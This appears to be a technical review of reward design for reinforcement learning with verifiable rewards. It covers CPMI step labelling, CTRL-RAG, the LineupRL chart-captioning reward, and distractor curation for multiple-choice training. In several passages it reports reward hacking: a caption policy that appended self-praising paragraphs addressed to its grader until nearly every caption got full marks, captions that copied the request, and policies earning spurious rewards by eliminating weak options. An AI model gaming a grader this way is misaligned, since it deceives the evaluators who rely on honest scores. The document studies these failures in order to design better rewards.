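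Lee and colleagues have the labelling model, Qwen3-8B-Base, generate four wrong answers to each question as distractors. If it keeps getting an easy question right, they alter the correct answer, for instance by changing a sign. They average each answer's log-probability over its tokens to correct for length. Because a model's probabilities shift with the wording of the prompt, they repeat the calculation with four templates that word the same instruction differently and average the results. With one reference answer, four distractors and four templates, each step requires 20 answer scores, which the model can compute without generating any text.

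The last stage turns the scores into *soft labels*, numbers between 0 and 1 that replace a plain right or wrong. Lee and colleagues subtract the median score, divide by the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median) and apply the S-shaped curve described earlier. If the median were 0.5 and the deviation 1, the two coat steps would get labels of 0.78 and 0.25. A step with the median score always gets 0.5, so about half of all steps get less, however many are sound. The labels therefore rank steps but aren't probabilities that a step is correct.

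Lee and colleagues then train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the labels. It never receives the reference or the distractors, so it can score solutions to new problems. To test it, they generate eight solutions per problem and choose the one with the highest average step score, a procedure called *best-of-8*.

### What the distractors contribute

An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each does, gives direct evidence that the distractors help. Lee and colleagues trained the step-scoring model on labels from the reference term alone, the distractor term alone, and both together. The AUC measures how well the model ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

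| Labels based on | AUC for steps | MATH500 accuracy, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference term only | 0.419 | 41.6% |
| Distractor term only | 0.725 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 50.4% |

With the reference term alone, the AUC is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the model ranks incorrect steps above correct ones more often than not. The distractor term accounts for most of the ability to tell correct steps from incorrect ones, but by itself it is no better than the reference term for choosing solutions. Only the combination does well on both measures. In the paper's main results, what appears to be the same method scores 48.2% on MATH500, which would still be 6.6 points above the reference term alone.

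Lee and colleagues attribute the failure of the reference term to reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task. But no policy trained against the score in these experiments, so reward hacking could not have occurred. The position of the steps might explain part of the result. The test counts every step after the first error as incorrect, so late steps are more likely to be labelled incorrect. Late steps also tend to contain numbers close to the final answer, which may raise that answer's probability. They would raise the probability of plausible wrong answers in the same way, so subtracting the wrong answers' scores would remove the effect. Lee and colleagues do not test this explanation.

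They used CPMI only to label steps and, through the trained model, to rerank finished solutions. Reinforcement learning would be a harder test, because a policy can change its writing to raise the score.

### CPMI compared with rollouts

CPMI's clearest advantage is efficiency. Labelling 10,000 solutions with it took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than Monte Carlo estimation with eight rollouts per step. AUC rose only slightly, from 0.759 to 0.765, while best-of-8 accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.4% to 48.2%.

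The differences are larger on two tests of step-level judgement, but they don't all favour CPMI. PRMBench covers nine kinds of judgement, such as whether a step is redundant or contradicts an earlier one. CPMI scored 58.8 there, against 38.8 for rollouts and 49.6 for *process advantage verifiers*, which add to the rollout score a measure of how much each step changes another model's chance of success. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, process advantage verifiers scored 36.6, plain CPMI 34.6 and rollouts 27.7. Each ProcessBench score balances accuracy on solutions with an error against accuracy on solutions without one. CPMI's lead over rollouts on ProcessBench depends on how the step-scoring model learns from its labels. When Lee and colleagues trained it to rank pairs of steps, rollout labels scored 37.9 and CPMI labels 35.6.

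CPMI is least reliable early in a solution, when the model is still far from any answer. Lee and colleagues therefore tried rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest, which raised the ProcessBench score to 36.8 and took 30% of the time needed for a full set of rollouts. Using rollouts for the first three steps raised the AUC to 0.804 and MATH500 accuracy to 56.6%, both well above the figures for either method alone. This took 56% of the time. The CPMI labels contributed to the combined method's performance, since replacing them with random labels after the first step lowered the AUC to 0.379.

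### The claimed link to the Jeffreys divergence

Lee and colleagues also argue that CPMI approximates the *Jeffreys divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let Q be the model's distribution over answers before a step and P its distribution afterwards. If L(a) = ln [P(a)/Q(a)], the Jeffreys divergence is

J = mean of L(a) for answers drawn from P − mean of L(a) for answers drawn from Q

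CPMI has the same form, but it replaces draws from P with the reference and draws from Q with the distractors, and both substitutions cause problems.

Draws from Q would include some right answers, but the procedure keeps only wrong ones. If the model gives the reference a probability of c before the step, the mean of L over all draws is c times L for the reference plus (1 − c) times the mean L for wrong answers. If the reference stands in for draws from P, the formula then gives J = (1 − c) × CPMI. CPMI is therefore 1.25 times the divergence on a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, and 10 times the divergence on one that it gets right 90% of the time. This does not change the ranking of steps within a question, but it exaggerates the scores of steps from easy questions in the pooled dataset. The procedure also departs from Q by using altered answers and by generating distractors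 with the prompt that Lee and colleagues print, which includes the reference and asks for wrong intermediate results or nearby numbers.

The other substitution is more serious because the reference is a good stand-in for draws from P only if the model almost always answers correctly after the step. This fails for the bad steps that the labels are supposed to catch. Suppose a step adds 20% of $80 back on, which changes the probability of $100 from 0.20 to 0.05 and that of $96 from 0.10 to 0.70. With all other answers lumped together, the Jeffreys divergence is 1.84 for this step and 0.72 for the good step, "divide by 0.8". The divergence measures how far the step moved the model, regardless of direction, and is never negative. CPMI gives the bad step −3.33 and the good one 1.79.

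CPMI is useful because it distinguishes reasoning that moves the model towards the right answer from reasoning that moves it away, which the Jeffreys divergence cannot do. The derivation fails, but this doesn't affect the experiments because they don't rely on it.

### Contrasting evidence instead of answers

*CTRL-RAG* uses a similar subtraction without a wrong answer. It concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model receives a question and bases its answer on documents found by a search. The policy writes an answer, and the training code computes its log-probability twice, once with all the documents and once without a key document. If several documents support the answer, the code removes each in turn and uses the one whose removal lowers the log-probability most. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities divided by the square root of the answer's length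 in tokens, or zero if the difference is 1 or less.

Suppose a 16-token answer has a log-probability of −2 with all the documents and −9 without the key one. The difference is 7, so the reward is 7/4, or 1.75. Another answer of the same length restates something the policy had already learned, with log-probabilities of −1 and −1.5. It gets zero reward, even if it is correct and more probable than the first. Because the reward is based on how much an answer depends on the document, an answer that repeats an error in the document can receive the full reward. *CTRL-RAG* calls such answers "faithfully wrong" and multiplies the reward by a right-or-wrong accuracy check, so that they get nothing. The check doesn't help a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken document, because the document doesn't make that answer more likely.

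The difference can also grow in two ways: the answers can become more probable with all the documents present, or less probable without the key document. In training, the first probability levelled off after an early rise while the second kept falling, so much of the later increase in reward came from that fall. The policy's accuracy without any documents stayed roughly level, which suggests that it was not losing knowledge. It more likely learned to write answers tied closely to the documents it was given.

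Without a correction for length, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers until it reached the token limit, and dividing by the full length stopped answers from growing at all. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had to be removed. Training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty strengths the developers tried, because the reward encourages the policy to make its own answers more probable while the penalty discourages any change.

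*CTRL-RAG* compares this reward with a plain accuracy reward on two models, each with and without reasoning before the answer. On PRGB, which tests whether answers follow the documents instead of the model's memory, the document contrast alone scored 0 to 3.6 points higher than the accuracy reward. The contrast combined with the accuracy check scored 1.0 to 3.0 points higher than the accuracy reward, and it had the highest average over all tests in three of the four settings.

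## Rewarding a description when a judge can pick its subject out of similar candidates

The scores for reasoning depend on a short reference answer whose probability a model can compute. A description has no such answer, because many captions could suit the same picture or chart. A designer can instead test whether a judge who sees only the caption and several similar items can pick out the one it describes. If the judge does this reliably, the caption probably contains something that sets that item apart.

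### Listener models in image captioning

Researchers in image captioning used this idea well before RLVR. Captioning models that imitate human captions tend to write generic ones. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that wrote the same sentence about a large airplane in the sky for a jet leaving a runway and for another above the clouds. As a stand-in for a human listener, the researchers used a retrieval model, which scores how well a caption matches an image. The captioning model lost reward if its caption matched the closest rival image in a batch of 128 nearly as well as the correct image. The rest of the reward came from CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, because the retrieval model doesn't penalise bad grammar.

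Luo and colleagues then showed people a caption with two similar images. When the captioning model was trained with the CIDEr reward alone, at least four out of five people picked the right image for 56.0% of captions. Adding the retrieval penalty raised this to 61.7% at a weight of 1 and 64.6% at a weight of 10. For captions written by people, the figure was 82.4%. The lower weight also improved the CIDEr score slightly, while the higher one reduced it and made the text less fluent. A second retrieval model, not used in training, also matched the new captions to their images more accurately, so the captioning model had not just learned to suit the first one.

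*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) used no human captions at this stage of training. CLIP used the model's caption to look for the right image among 99 random others, and the reward was the logarithm of the candidate share. When people used captions to pick from ten similar images, they were right 47.6% of the time with captions the model wrote after this training and 36.2% with those it wrote before. With the original captions from the web, which are often vague, they were right 42.8% of the time.

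The distractors may contribute little to the improvement. When Dessì and colleagues compared reward formulas, CLIP picked the right image from 100 candidates 86.2% of the time if the captioning model had been trained on the logarithm of the candidate share, and 85.2% of the time if it had been trained on plain similarity between caption and image, which needs no distractors. Both the training distractors and the other 99 test candidates were random, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with distractors produces captions that help people tell similar images apart. Replacing five or ten of the random distractors with look-alikes gave mixed results, and Dessì and colleagues suspect that the harder task taught the captioning model more of CLIP's quirks. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) uses only moderately similar images as distractors because the most similar ones are likely to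 confuse the model.

Listener rewards are still in use. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026), the listener model predicts where people look as they take in a description, so the reward depends on how they find the right object as well as whether they find it. In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a caption to retrieve five images from a large collection. The reward is higher if those images resemble the original and each other, so a caption can earn partial credit for retrieving similar images, and no one has to pick distractors by hand.

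### How LineupRL scores a caption

LineupRL, the chart-captioning method of Zhang and colleagues, uses an ordinary language model as the judge instead of a retrieval model. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, picks among four candidate series without seeing the chart. It reads each series as a list of numbers, all printed to the same precision. The policy has 3 billion parameters, and its charts carry only a few axis labels.

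The three distractors are real series of the same length as the right one. The training code looks for series with a similar mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, and rejects any that overlap the right one by more than a fifth of its length. It draws a new three from the eight nearest each time, so that the model can't tailor its captions to a fixed set.

Because judges tend to favour certain positions in a list, the judge answers four times, with the right series in a different position each time. The reward is the fraction of correct picks, which the code then doubles. A caption that leads the judge to the right series in three of the four positions scores 0.75 before doubling. A judge that ignored the caption and always chose the second candidate would be right once in four, so every caption would get the same reward and the policy would have nothing to learn from. Each training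 step covers 32 charts with eight captions each, so the judge must give 1,024 answers.

Training the policy raised the judge's accuracy on held-out charts from 58.6% to 90.4% when it used the policy's captions. The judge's accuracy was 68.3% with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family.

### Imitation, questions and grades

Zhang and colleagues also trained the same starting model in three other ways. The first was supervised training to imitate the 72-billion-parameter model's captions. The second used an *answerability* reward, the fraction of multiple-choice questions about a chart that a language model can answer from the caption alone. The third rewarded the model with a grade from 1 to 10, given by a judge that saw the right series as numbers but saw no alternatives. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplied both rewards, as well as LineupRL's.

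The table shows results on two collections of time series, BEDTime and CaTS-Bench. *Entailment* is the fraction of existing descriptions that follow from the new caption, according to a separate model. For CaTS-Bench, Claude Opus 5 first removed dates, places and numbers that the charts don't show. *Identification* is the average accuracy of two judges not used in training, and guessing would give 0.25.

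| Captions from | Entailment, BEDTime | Entailment, CaTS-Bench | Identification, BEDTime | Identification, CaTS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B model | 0.296 | 0.352 | 0.550 | 0.751 |
| 72B model | 0.320 | 0.440 | 0.605 | 0.803 |
| Supervised training | 0.281 | 0.408 | 0.570 | 0.760 |
| Answerability reward | 0.286 | 0.299 | 0.448 | 0.599 |
| Judge's grade | 0.118 | 0.033 | 0.544 | 0.694 |
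| LineupRL | 0.400 | 0.611 | 0.709 | 0.886 |

Training on the judge's grade led the policy to praise its own captions. Of these captions, 99.9% ended with a paragraph addressed to the grader, and these paragraphs made up 43.8% of the text. One included the claim that anyone could redraw the chart exactly from the description. The judge had instructions to put accuracy first and not to reward length, but by step 410 it was giving nearly every caption full marks, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from. No LineupRL caption had such a paragraph. Praise fits all four candidates equally well, so it can't help the judge choose among them.

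The fall in entailment to 0.118 and 0.033 probably overstates the damage, because the graded captions evidently kept much of their information despite the padding. Identification fell much less, and the captions also did fairly well in tests that used no judge. For these, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to reconstruct or forecast a series from its caption alone. In five of the eight tests, the graded policy's captions ranked second among those of the four trained policies. LineupRL's captions had the lowest average error in all eight, although one lead was too small to separate from noise.

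The answerability reward failed because of its questions. A vision-language model wrote ten for each chart, but only 28% passed a check against the numbers. The instructions had ruled out questions about exact values, and nearly all the questions that passed were about which stretch of time contained some feature. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, the resulting caption mentions 21 positions in time but no values, so it is of little use for telling similar series apart.

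The same kind of reward works better for pictures. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept only questions that a model could answer with the picture but not without it. Its 3-billion-parameter captioning model roughly matched a 72-billion-parameter one on a test of how informative the captions were. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a bonus that shrinks once a caption passes 2,048 tokens, because a policy might otherwise pad its captions to cover more possible questions.

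The LineupRL comparison calls for some caution because each policy comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results would change in a second one. Zhang and colleagues also observe that entailment varies with caption length, and LineupRL's captions are just over half as long as the untrained model's. Shorter captions alone can't explain the gain, though, because a version trained with six candidates wrote even shorter ones and had lower entailment.

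### Changing the candidates and the judge

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with random series of the same length as distractors. The training reward was higher than with the nearest series, but the captions were worse. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.982 with random distractors and 0.872 with the nearest ones. Entailment, averaged over the two collections, rose from 0.324 before training to 0.354 with random distractors and 0.506 with the nearest ones. Random distractors also led to a lower score for identification among similar series (0.704 against 0.797), and to errors that were 21% higher in forecasting and 14% higher in reconstruction.

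A random distractor series usually differs from the correct one in its general level, so a caption can earn full reward just by giving the values as around 50. If all four candidates have values around 50, the caption has to describe the shape. The training reward therefore can't be used to compare sets of distractors, because an easier set raises the reward whether or not the captions improve.

Distractors can also let the judge find the right series without reading the caption. This leakage makes the reward far less sensitive to what the policy writes. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues made distractors by editing the right series, for instance by shuffling or reversing it. The judge then found the right series 72.5% of the time without a caption, presumably because the edited ones looked unnatural. With real neighbouring series as distractors, the two judges used for evaluation were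 right between 18% and 29% of the time without a caption, which is close to guessing.

Raising the number of candidates from four to eight had mixed effects. Average entailment fell from 0.506 to 0.366 and forecasting errors rose by 11%, while reconstruction hardly changed. Identification improved on BEDTime, where the judge's accuracy in matching a series to one of several captions rose from 0.638 to 0.796, and its accuracy in picking the series that fits a caption rose from 0.709 to 0.790. Zhang and colleagues describe identification as a tie, which is true only of the measure they plotted, matching a series to a caption on CaTS-Bench.

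They attribute the losses to a noisier reward. Given existing captions for series like those in training, the judge picked the right series about 78% of the time among four candidates and 64% among eight. Noise alone would not explain why identification improved on BEDTime. A larger set of candidates may also push the policy to focus more on small distinguishing details and less on the overall shape, which most of the existing descriptions cover. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

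Smaller judges mostly hurt the descriptions. With a judge of 7 or 3 billion parameters, entailment was no better than before training. Compared with LineupRL's usual captions, those from the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge led to forecasting errors 37% higher and reconstruction errors 39% higher, and on CaTS-Bench they were more than twice as long. Yet identification on BEDTime was 0.710 with the 7-billion judge and 0.715 with the 3-billion one, about the same as with the 14-billion judge. A policy trained with a weak judge can therefore learn to make a series recognisable without learning to describe it well.

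### Comparing a region with the whole picture

The segmentation reward of Yang and colleagues uses two candidates, the object's region and the whole picture, and the caption has to fit the region better. Training also rewards the policy for correct formatting and for marking the object's position accurately. A separate model then draws the outline. Training used only 3,000 examples.

On ReasonSeg, a test whose questions require some inference, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. The reasoning that the policy wrote before its answer shrank from 112 tokens to 69, even though the new reward doesn't score it. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to find what is distinctive about the object makes the policy spend less time on the rest of the scene.

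Yang and colleagues also tried using the difference between the two CLIP scores as the reward, instead of a fixed 1. Overlap on ReasonSeg was 57.6%, no better than without the caption reward, and results on three simpler tests were 0.5 to 1.5 points worse. Multiplying the difference by the caption's fit to the region gave 58.4%. The researchers blame noise and changes of scale in the continuous rewards. The reward's small size may also matter. With CLIP scores of about 0.26 for the region and 0.23 for the picture, the difference is only 0.03, while the other parts of the reward give a full point for each success. None of the versions they compared enlarges the difference to a similar scale. They also don't include a version that rewards only the fit to the region, so it isn't clear that the gain comes from the comparison.

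The policy can also earn this reward by copying the request. One request in the paper reads "The spare tire that is not used currently", and the trained policy's caption repeats it word for word. The policy did find the tire, but CLIP compares the caption with the true region regardless of where the policy draws its box, so the same caption would have scored as well if the policy had marked the wrong object. LineupRL avoids this problem because its policy receives the same instruction for every chart.

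### False statements that still identify the subject

Zhang and colleagues concede that a caption can identify the right series and still contain false statements. Suppose four series have similar averages and ranges, but only the right one has its lowest point at the end. A caption correctly places the low point there but adds a peak in the middle that never happened. If none of the four has such a peak, the invented detail counts against all of them equally and, like a vague true statement, doesn't affect the judge's choice. The judge can still pick the right series whichever position it appears in, and the caption gets full reward. The false claim lowers the reward only if it fits one of the distractors better than it fits the right series.

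Human readers can also pick the right image from a caption that is partly wrong. In the study by Dessì and colleagues, one caption wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird, but its mention of a pink nose was enough for a person to find the right image. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) warns that naively optimising a captioning model for retrieval can make its captions less faithful and increase hallucination.

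The entailment results measure whether a caption covers what existing descriptions say, so they don't show how often LineupRL's captions contain such errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report the reverse, whether those descriptions support everything in the caption. The low reconstruction errors are more reassuring, since a model could hardly recover a series from mostly wrong captions, but they would not reveal an occasional invented detail.

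A high identification score doesn't guarantee a good description. On CaTS-Bench, captions from a 14-billion-parameter language model that read the raw numbers scored 0.991 on identification, compared with 0.886 for LineupRL. They scored lower on entailment, at 0.535 against LineupRL's 0.611. Fine numerical detail helps a judge find the right series even when the caption says less about the series' overall course.

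One possible remedy is to reward correctness separately, as *CCCaption* (2026) does for pictures alongside a reward for completeness. For time series, this would require checking a caption's claims against the numbers. The 14-billion-parameter judge was used for this when grading captions, but it gave full marks to text that praised itself. Ordinary code can check some claims more reliably, such as where the lowest value falls. Zhang and colleagues already used code this way to vet the questions for the answerability reward.

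## Choosing the distractors: strength, number, source and mistakes

Zhang and colleagues got better captions with nearest-neighbour distractors than with random ones. The effect of a weak distractor is easier to see in multiple-choice questions, where the policy can reach the right answer by ruling out the distractor instead of solving the problem. Guo and colleagues studied this by changing only the distractors in existing questions.

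### How flawed reasoning earns a reward

Guo and colleagues model the chance that a completion with flawed reasoning still picks the right option:

P(right option | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining term, s, is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the right option when the policy isn't guessing, for instance because the other options look absurd. Stronger distractors lower s, and more options lower λ/n. With λ = 0.4, the formula gives:

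| Options | s | Part due to s | Part due to guessing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, weak distractors | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Ten, weak distractors | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Four, strong distractors | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Two, strong distractor | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With weak distractors, going from four options to ten reduces the total only from 0.46 to 0.40, while using stronger distractors in the four-option question reduces it to 0.22. Even a two-option question with a strong distractor does better than a ten-option question with weak ones. The rate of spurious rewards is the total multiplied by the share of completions with flawed reasoning. If that share is one half, 23% of completions get a spurious reward when the four-option question has weak distractors, and 11% do when it has strong ones.

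These inputs are illustrative, since Guo and colleagues don't estimate λ or s. The two parts are also less separate than they appear in the formula, because any extra option might be tempting and lower s.

Elimination is probably more harmful than guessing at the same rate, because a policy can't learn to guess better but can learn to spot implausible options, which GRPO will reinforce. Gupta and Joshi warn that wrongly given rewards can stall or collapse training if the policy can learn to trigger them, sometimes even when they are rare at first. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes arithmetic experiments in which systematic errors of this kind led to collapse and random ones did not.

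A question with weak distractors can still be useful, though. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) recommends checking any noisy reward early by subtracting the rate at which it rewards incorrect outputs from the rate at which it rewards correct ones. If the difference is zero or less, more training won't help. Assuming sound reasoning always leads to the right option, the difference is 0.54 for the four weak options and 0.78 for the four strong ones.

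### The two-option experiment

Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects, and set aside 1,413 for testing. They cut each training question down to two options, the right answer and one of the nine distractors. To choose the distractor, they had a model answer the full question eight times and measured each distractor's *strength*, its share of the wrong answers. For example, a distractor that the model chose in three of five wrong answers had a strength of 0.6.

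They then trained two policies on the shortened questions and tested them on questions with all ten options:

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the policy itself | 49.36% | 39.87% |
| Random | 52.44% | 46.66% |
| Strongest for the policy itself | 53.22% | 46.98% |
| Strongest for the other policy | 52.25% | 46.94% |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13% | 46.41% |

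Compared with a random distractor, the weakest one lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 6.8. The strongest one raised their scores by 0.8 and 0.3 points, or about 11 and 5 test questions. In this experiment, avoiding weak distractors mattered much more than finding the strongest ones.

A likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. With eight completions per question, as in this experiment, a policy that is right 95% of the time gets eight identical rewards in 66% of groups. This happens in 17% of groups at 80% accuracy and 1% at 50%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from making trivial questions moderately difficult. The training records fit this explanation. With the weakest distractors, the share of questions that the policy got right in every sample rose quickly, and its responses became shorter.

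Guo and colleagues conclude that a policy learns most from distractors chosen based on its own errors. The evidence for this is thin. For Qwen, distractors based on its own errors beat those based on Llama's by 0.04 points, less than one test question. Better evidence is that distractors chosen using DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, did slightly worse than random ones for both policies. A stronger model makes different mistakes, and on many questions it may make none in eight attempts. All nine distractors then have a strength of zero, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

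### The number of options

All the policies in that experiment had a handicap, because they trained with two options and took a test with ten. Guo and colleagues measured the effect by training and testing with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options in every combination. They repeated the two extremes with a larger model:

| Policy | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% |
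| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61% | 46.66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68% | 50.07% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.13% | 62.92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.79% | 67.94% |

Llama always did best when training and test questions had the same number of options. Qwen2-7B had two small exceptions, such as doing best on the eight-option test after training with ten. A mismatch hurts partly because the models favor certain letters. Policies trained on two options chose A and B too often, even when Guo and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over the ten positions.

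When training questions have fewer options than test questions, adding generated distractors until the numbers match recovers much of the lost accuracy. When each policy wrote eight extra options for its own two-option training questions, Llama's score on the ten-option test rose from 52.4% to 56.1% and Qwen's from 46.7% to 50.7%. Llama still fell short of the 58.6% it reached with the original ten options, while Qwen slightly exceeded its 50.1%. Using larger models to write the extra options changed the scores by no more than 0.3 points. If the number of options at test time is unknown, training on a mixture of option counts is a safe choice, since its average score over the five tests came within 0.5 points of the best single count for both policies.

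More options also make spurious rewards rarer. Guo and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 judge whether the reasoning in sampled responses was sound, and people verified its judgements. Going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro lowered the rate of spurious rewards from 0.241 to 0.095. On MedQA, which uses medical licensing exam questions, better distractors lowered it from 0.260 to 0.110. The two reductions can't be ranked because they come from different questions. The MMLU-Pro reduction also isn't purely an effect of number, because restoring eight original distractors brings back some strong ones.

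### Iterative Distractor Curation

The better distractors in that last comparison came from Iterative Distractor Curation (IDC), which Guo and colleagues designed to replace the weak options in existing questions. A MedQA question has three distractors, and IDC treats it as follows:

1. The policy answers the question several times. Distractors that attract at least one wrong answer stay, and the others lose their place.
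2. If fewer than three remain, a generator model writes replacements. A separate check rejects any that mean the same as the right answer. The policy then answers the question with the new options, and those that attract wrong answers stay.
3. Once there are three working distractors, the generator writes one challenger at a time. The challenger replaces the weakest distractor if it has a higher strength.
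4. After seven rounds, IDC selects the version of the question with the most working distractors. If several versions tie, it takes the one that the policy gets right least often. Original distractors fill any places that are still empty.

In one example, a patient becomes dizzy five days after a heart attack, and the question asks which heart murmur a doctor should expect. The policy got the original version right every time. The first successful round produced two murmurs that misled it, and the second produced a third. Two stronger ones then replaced earlier choices. The generator produced these distractors despite misunderstanding the case. It attributed the correct murmur to a leaking mitral valve, but the raised oxygen level in the patient's pulmonary artery points to a hole between the lower chambers of the heart.

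Strength is a distractor's share of the wrong answers, so a challenger can win in step 3 just because the policy makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weakest distractor attracted one of five wrong answers, for a strength of 0.20. With the challenger in its place, the policy makes only three mistakes, one of them by choosing the challenger. The challenger wins with a strength of 0.33, even though it attracted no more answers than the old distractor and the question became easier. Step 4 reduces this problem by comparing how often the policy gets each version right.

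Guo and colleagues trained both policies on MedQA and averaged their accuracy over five medical tests:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Open questions, without those that need their options | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| IDC | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are relative to the untrained models. IDC gained 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama over ordinary RLVR on the original questions.

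Three repeated runs don't show whether that smaller advantage is reliable, because the baseline in that comparison is labeled ordinary RLVR but its averages of 39.33% and 48.59% almost exactly match those of the untrained models. The runs do show that IDC's average varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. In a separate test on law questions, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 71.1% with IDC and 68.3% with ordinary RLVR over three runs. That test has only about 100 questions, so the difference is roughly three questions.

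For about 10,000 questions, IDC took an hour and a half on eight H200 processors, while the training that followed took 18 to 20 hours. Asking a model to improve all three distractors at once, without measuring their strength, gave worse results.

### Who should write the distractors

The policy can write its own distractors about as well as a larger model can. Llama averaged 52.5% with distractors it generated itself and 51.9% with those from each of four larger models. Qwen averaged 42.4% with its own and between 41.5% and 42.6% with the others.

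Generated distractors can also mislead models more often than those written by experts. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning, includes 896 questions with one expert-written distractor and two generated ones. When 17 models answered these questions, they chose the expert's distractor in 22% of their wrong answers and each generated one in about 39% on average. However, being chosen often doesn't prove that a distractor is good, because models would also choose one that was actually correct.

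Varied distractors are harder to get from generators. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that distractors from different language models resembled one another and mostly differed from those written by people. A policy trained only on model-written distractors might learn to recognise their style.

*OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark on cell biology, builds its distractors from mistakes that models have made. Several models answer each question 12 times without seeing any options, and a judge picks out the poor answers, with preference for errors that several models share. Another model rewrites the chosen answers to match the right answer's syntax, detail and length while keeping the mistake. A reviewer then selects five, and three people must all approve the finished question. This takes more work than asking a generator for plausible errors, but each distractor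 contains a mistake that a model has made.

### The case for open questions

Many developers prefer to remove the options from multiple-choice questions, as in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). *FEVO* (2025) does this for finance questions and sometimes turns the options of one question into several open questions.

In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from the training questions for a 7-billion-parameter model, and its average accuracy rose from 55.66% to 56.87%. They attribute the gain to the model no longer having a one-in-four chance of guessing right. They didn't measure or improve the strength of the distractors, so their experiment compares open questions only with multiple-choice questions of unknown quality.

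A short list of answers can also change how a policy reasons. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA. Partway through training, the model began to state its answer first and justify it afterwards, and its reasoning became much shorter. They suspect the listed options caused this, since it hadn't appeared in work on mathematics or code. When they penalised the habit, the model still revealed the answer early, but in different words. Even so, it was about 8 points more accurate on a different medical test than a model trained to imitate the answers.

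Converting multiple-choice questions to open ones also has drawbacks. Some questions make no sense without their options, and Akter and colleagues discarded these, along with open questions whose answers were longer than ten words. Their exact-match check also rejected correct answers that were worded differently. A model can compare the answers instead, but it must be accurate. On 456 difficult cases, the first such model in *Seed1.5-Thinking* was right 82.7% of the time. A second, which reasons before it decides, was right 99.3% of the time but needs far more computing power.

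In Guo and colleagues' comparison, conversion didn't help Qwen, and it helped Llama less than IDC did. But four of their five tests were multiple-choice, which favours training with options. On PubMedQA, the only short-answer test, Llama scored 77.6% after IDC and between 78.3% and 78.8% after three kinds of conversion, while Qwen still did best with IDC.

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) converts in the opposite direction, from open problems to easier formats such as multiple choice. It starts with problems that a model fails in all 64 attempts, which leaves GRPO nothing to reward. Given four options, the model got 33.8% of them right, though it had to write out the answer's value and not just its letter. If it either solved a problem or guessed at random, about two thirds of those right answers were guesses. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts still let it solve 11.1%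 of the original open problems, compared with 15.5% when the format had ten options and 18.9% when the model completed a partly hidden answer. Spurious rewards are evidently tolerable when the alternative is no reward, although formats that reveal less about the answer transfer better.

Multiple-choice options can also help when answers are hard to check. In *Asking like Socrates* (2025), reinforcement learning on questions about satellite and aerial images was unstable with free-form answers but stable with multiple choice. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to choose the better of two responses to a creative or subjective request. Training on these choices alone made the policy's own responses much shorter, so the researchers added a small amount of ordinary RLHF.

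### Distractors that are actually correct

A search for strong distractors will also find mislabelled ones, because a policy that reasons well will sometimes choose an option that is correct but marked wrong. Under IDC, that choice would count as evidence that the distractor is strong.

Guo and colleagues looked for candidate distractors that were equivalent to the right answer in 5,000 MedQA questions. Over seven rounds of generation, their check found 652, including "Vitamin B1" where the answer was "Thiamine". These came from only 222 questions (4.4%), an average of about three per affected question. IDC rejected all of them.

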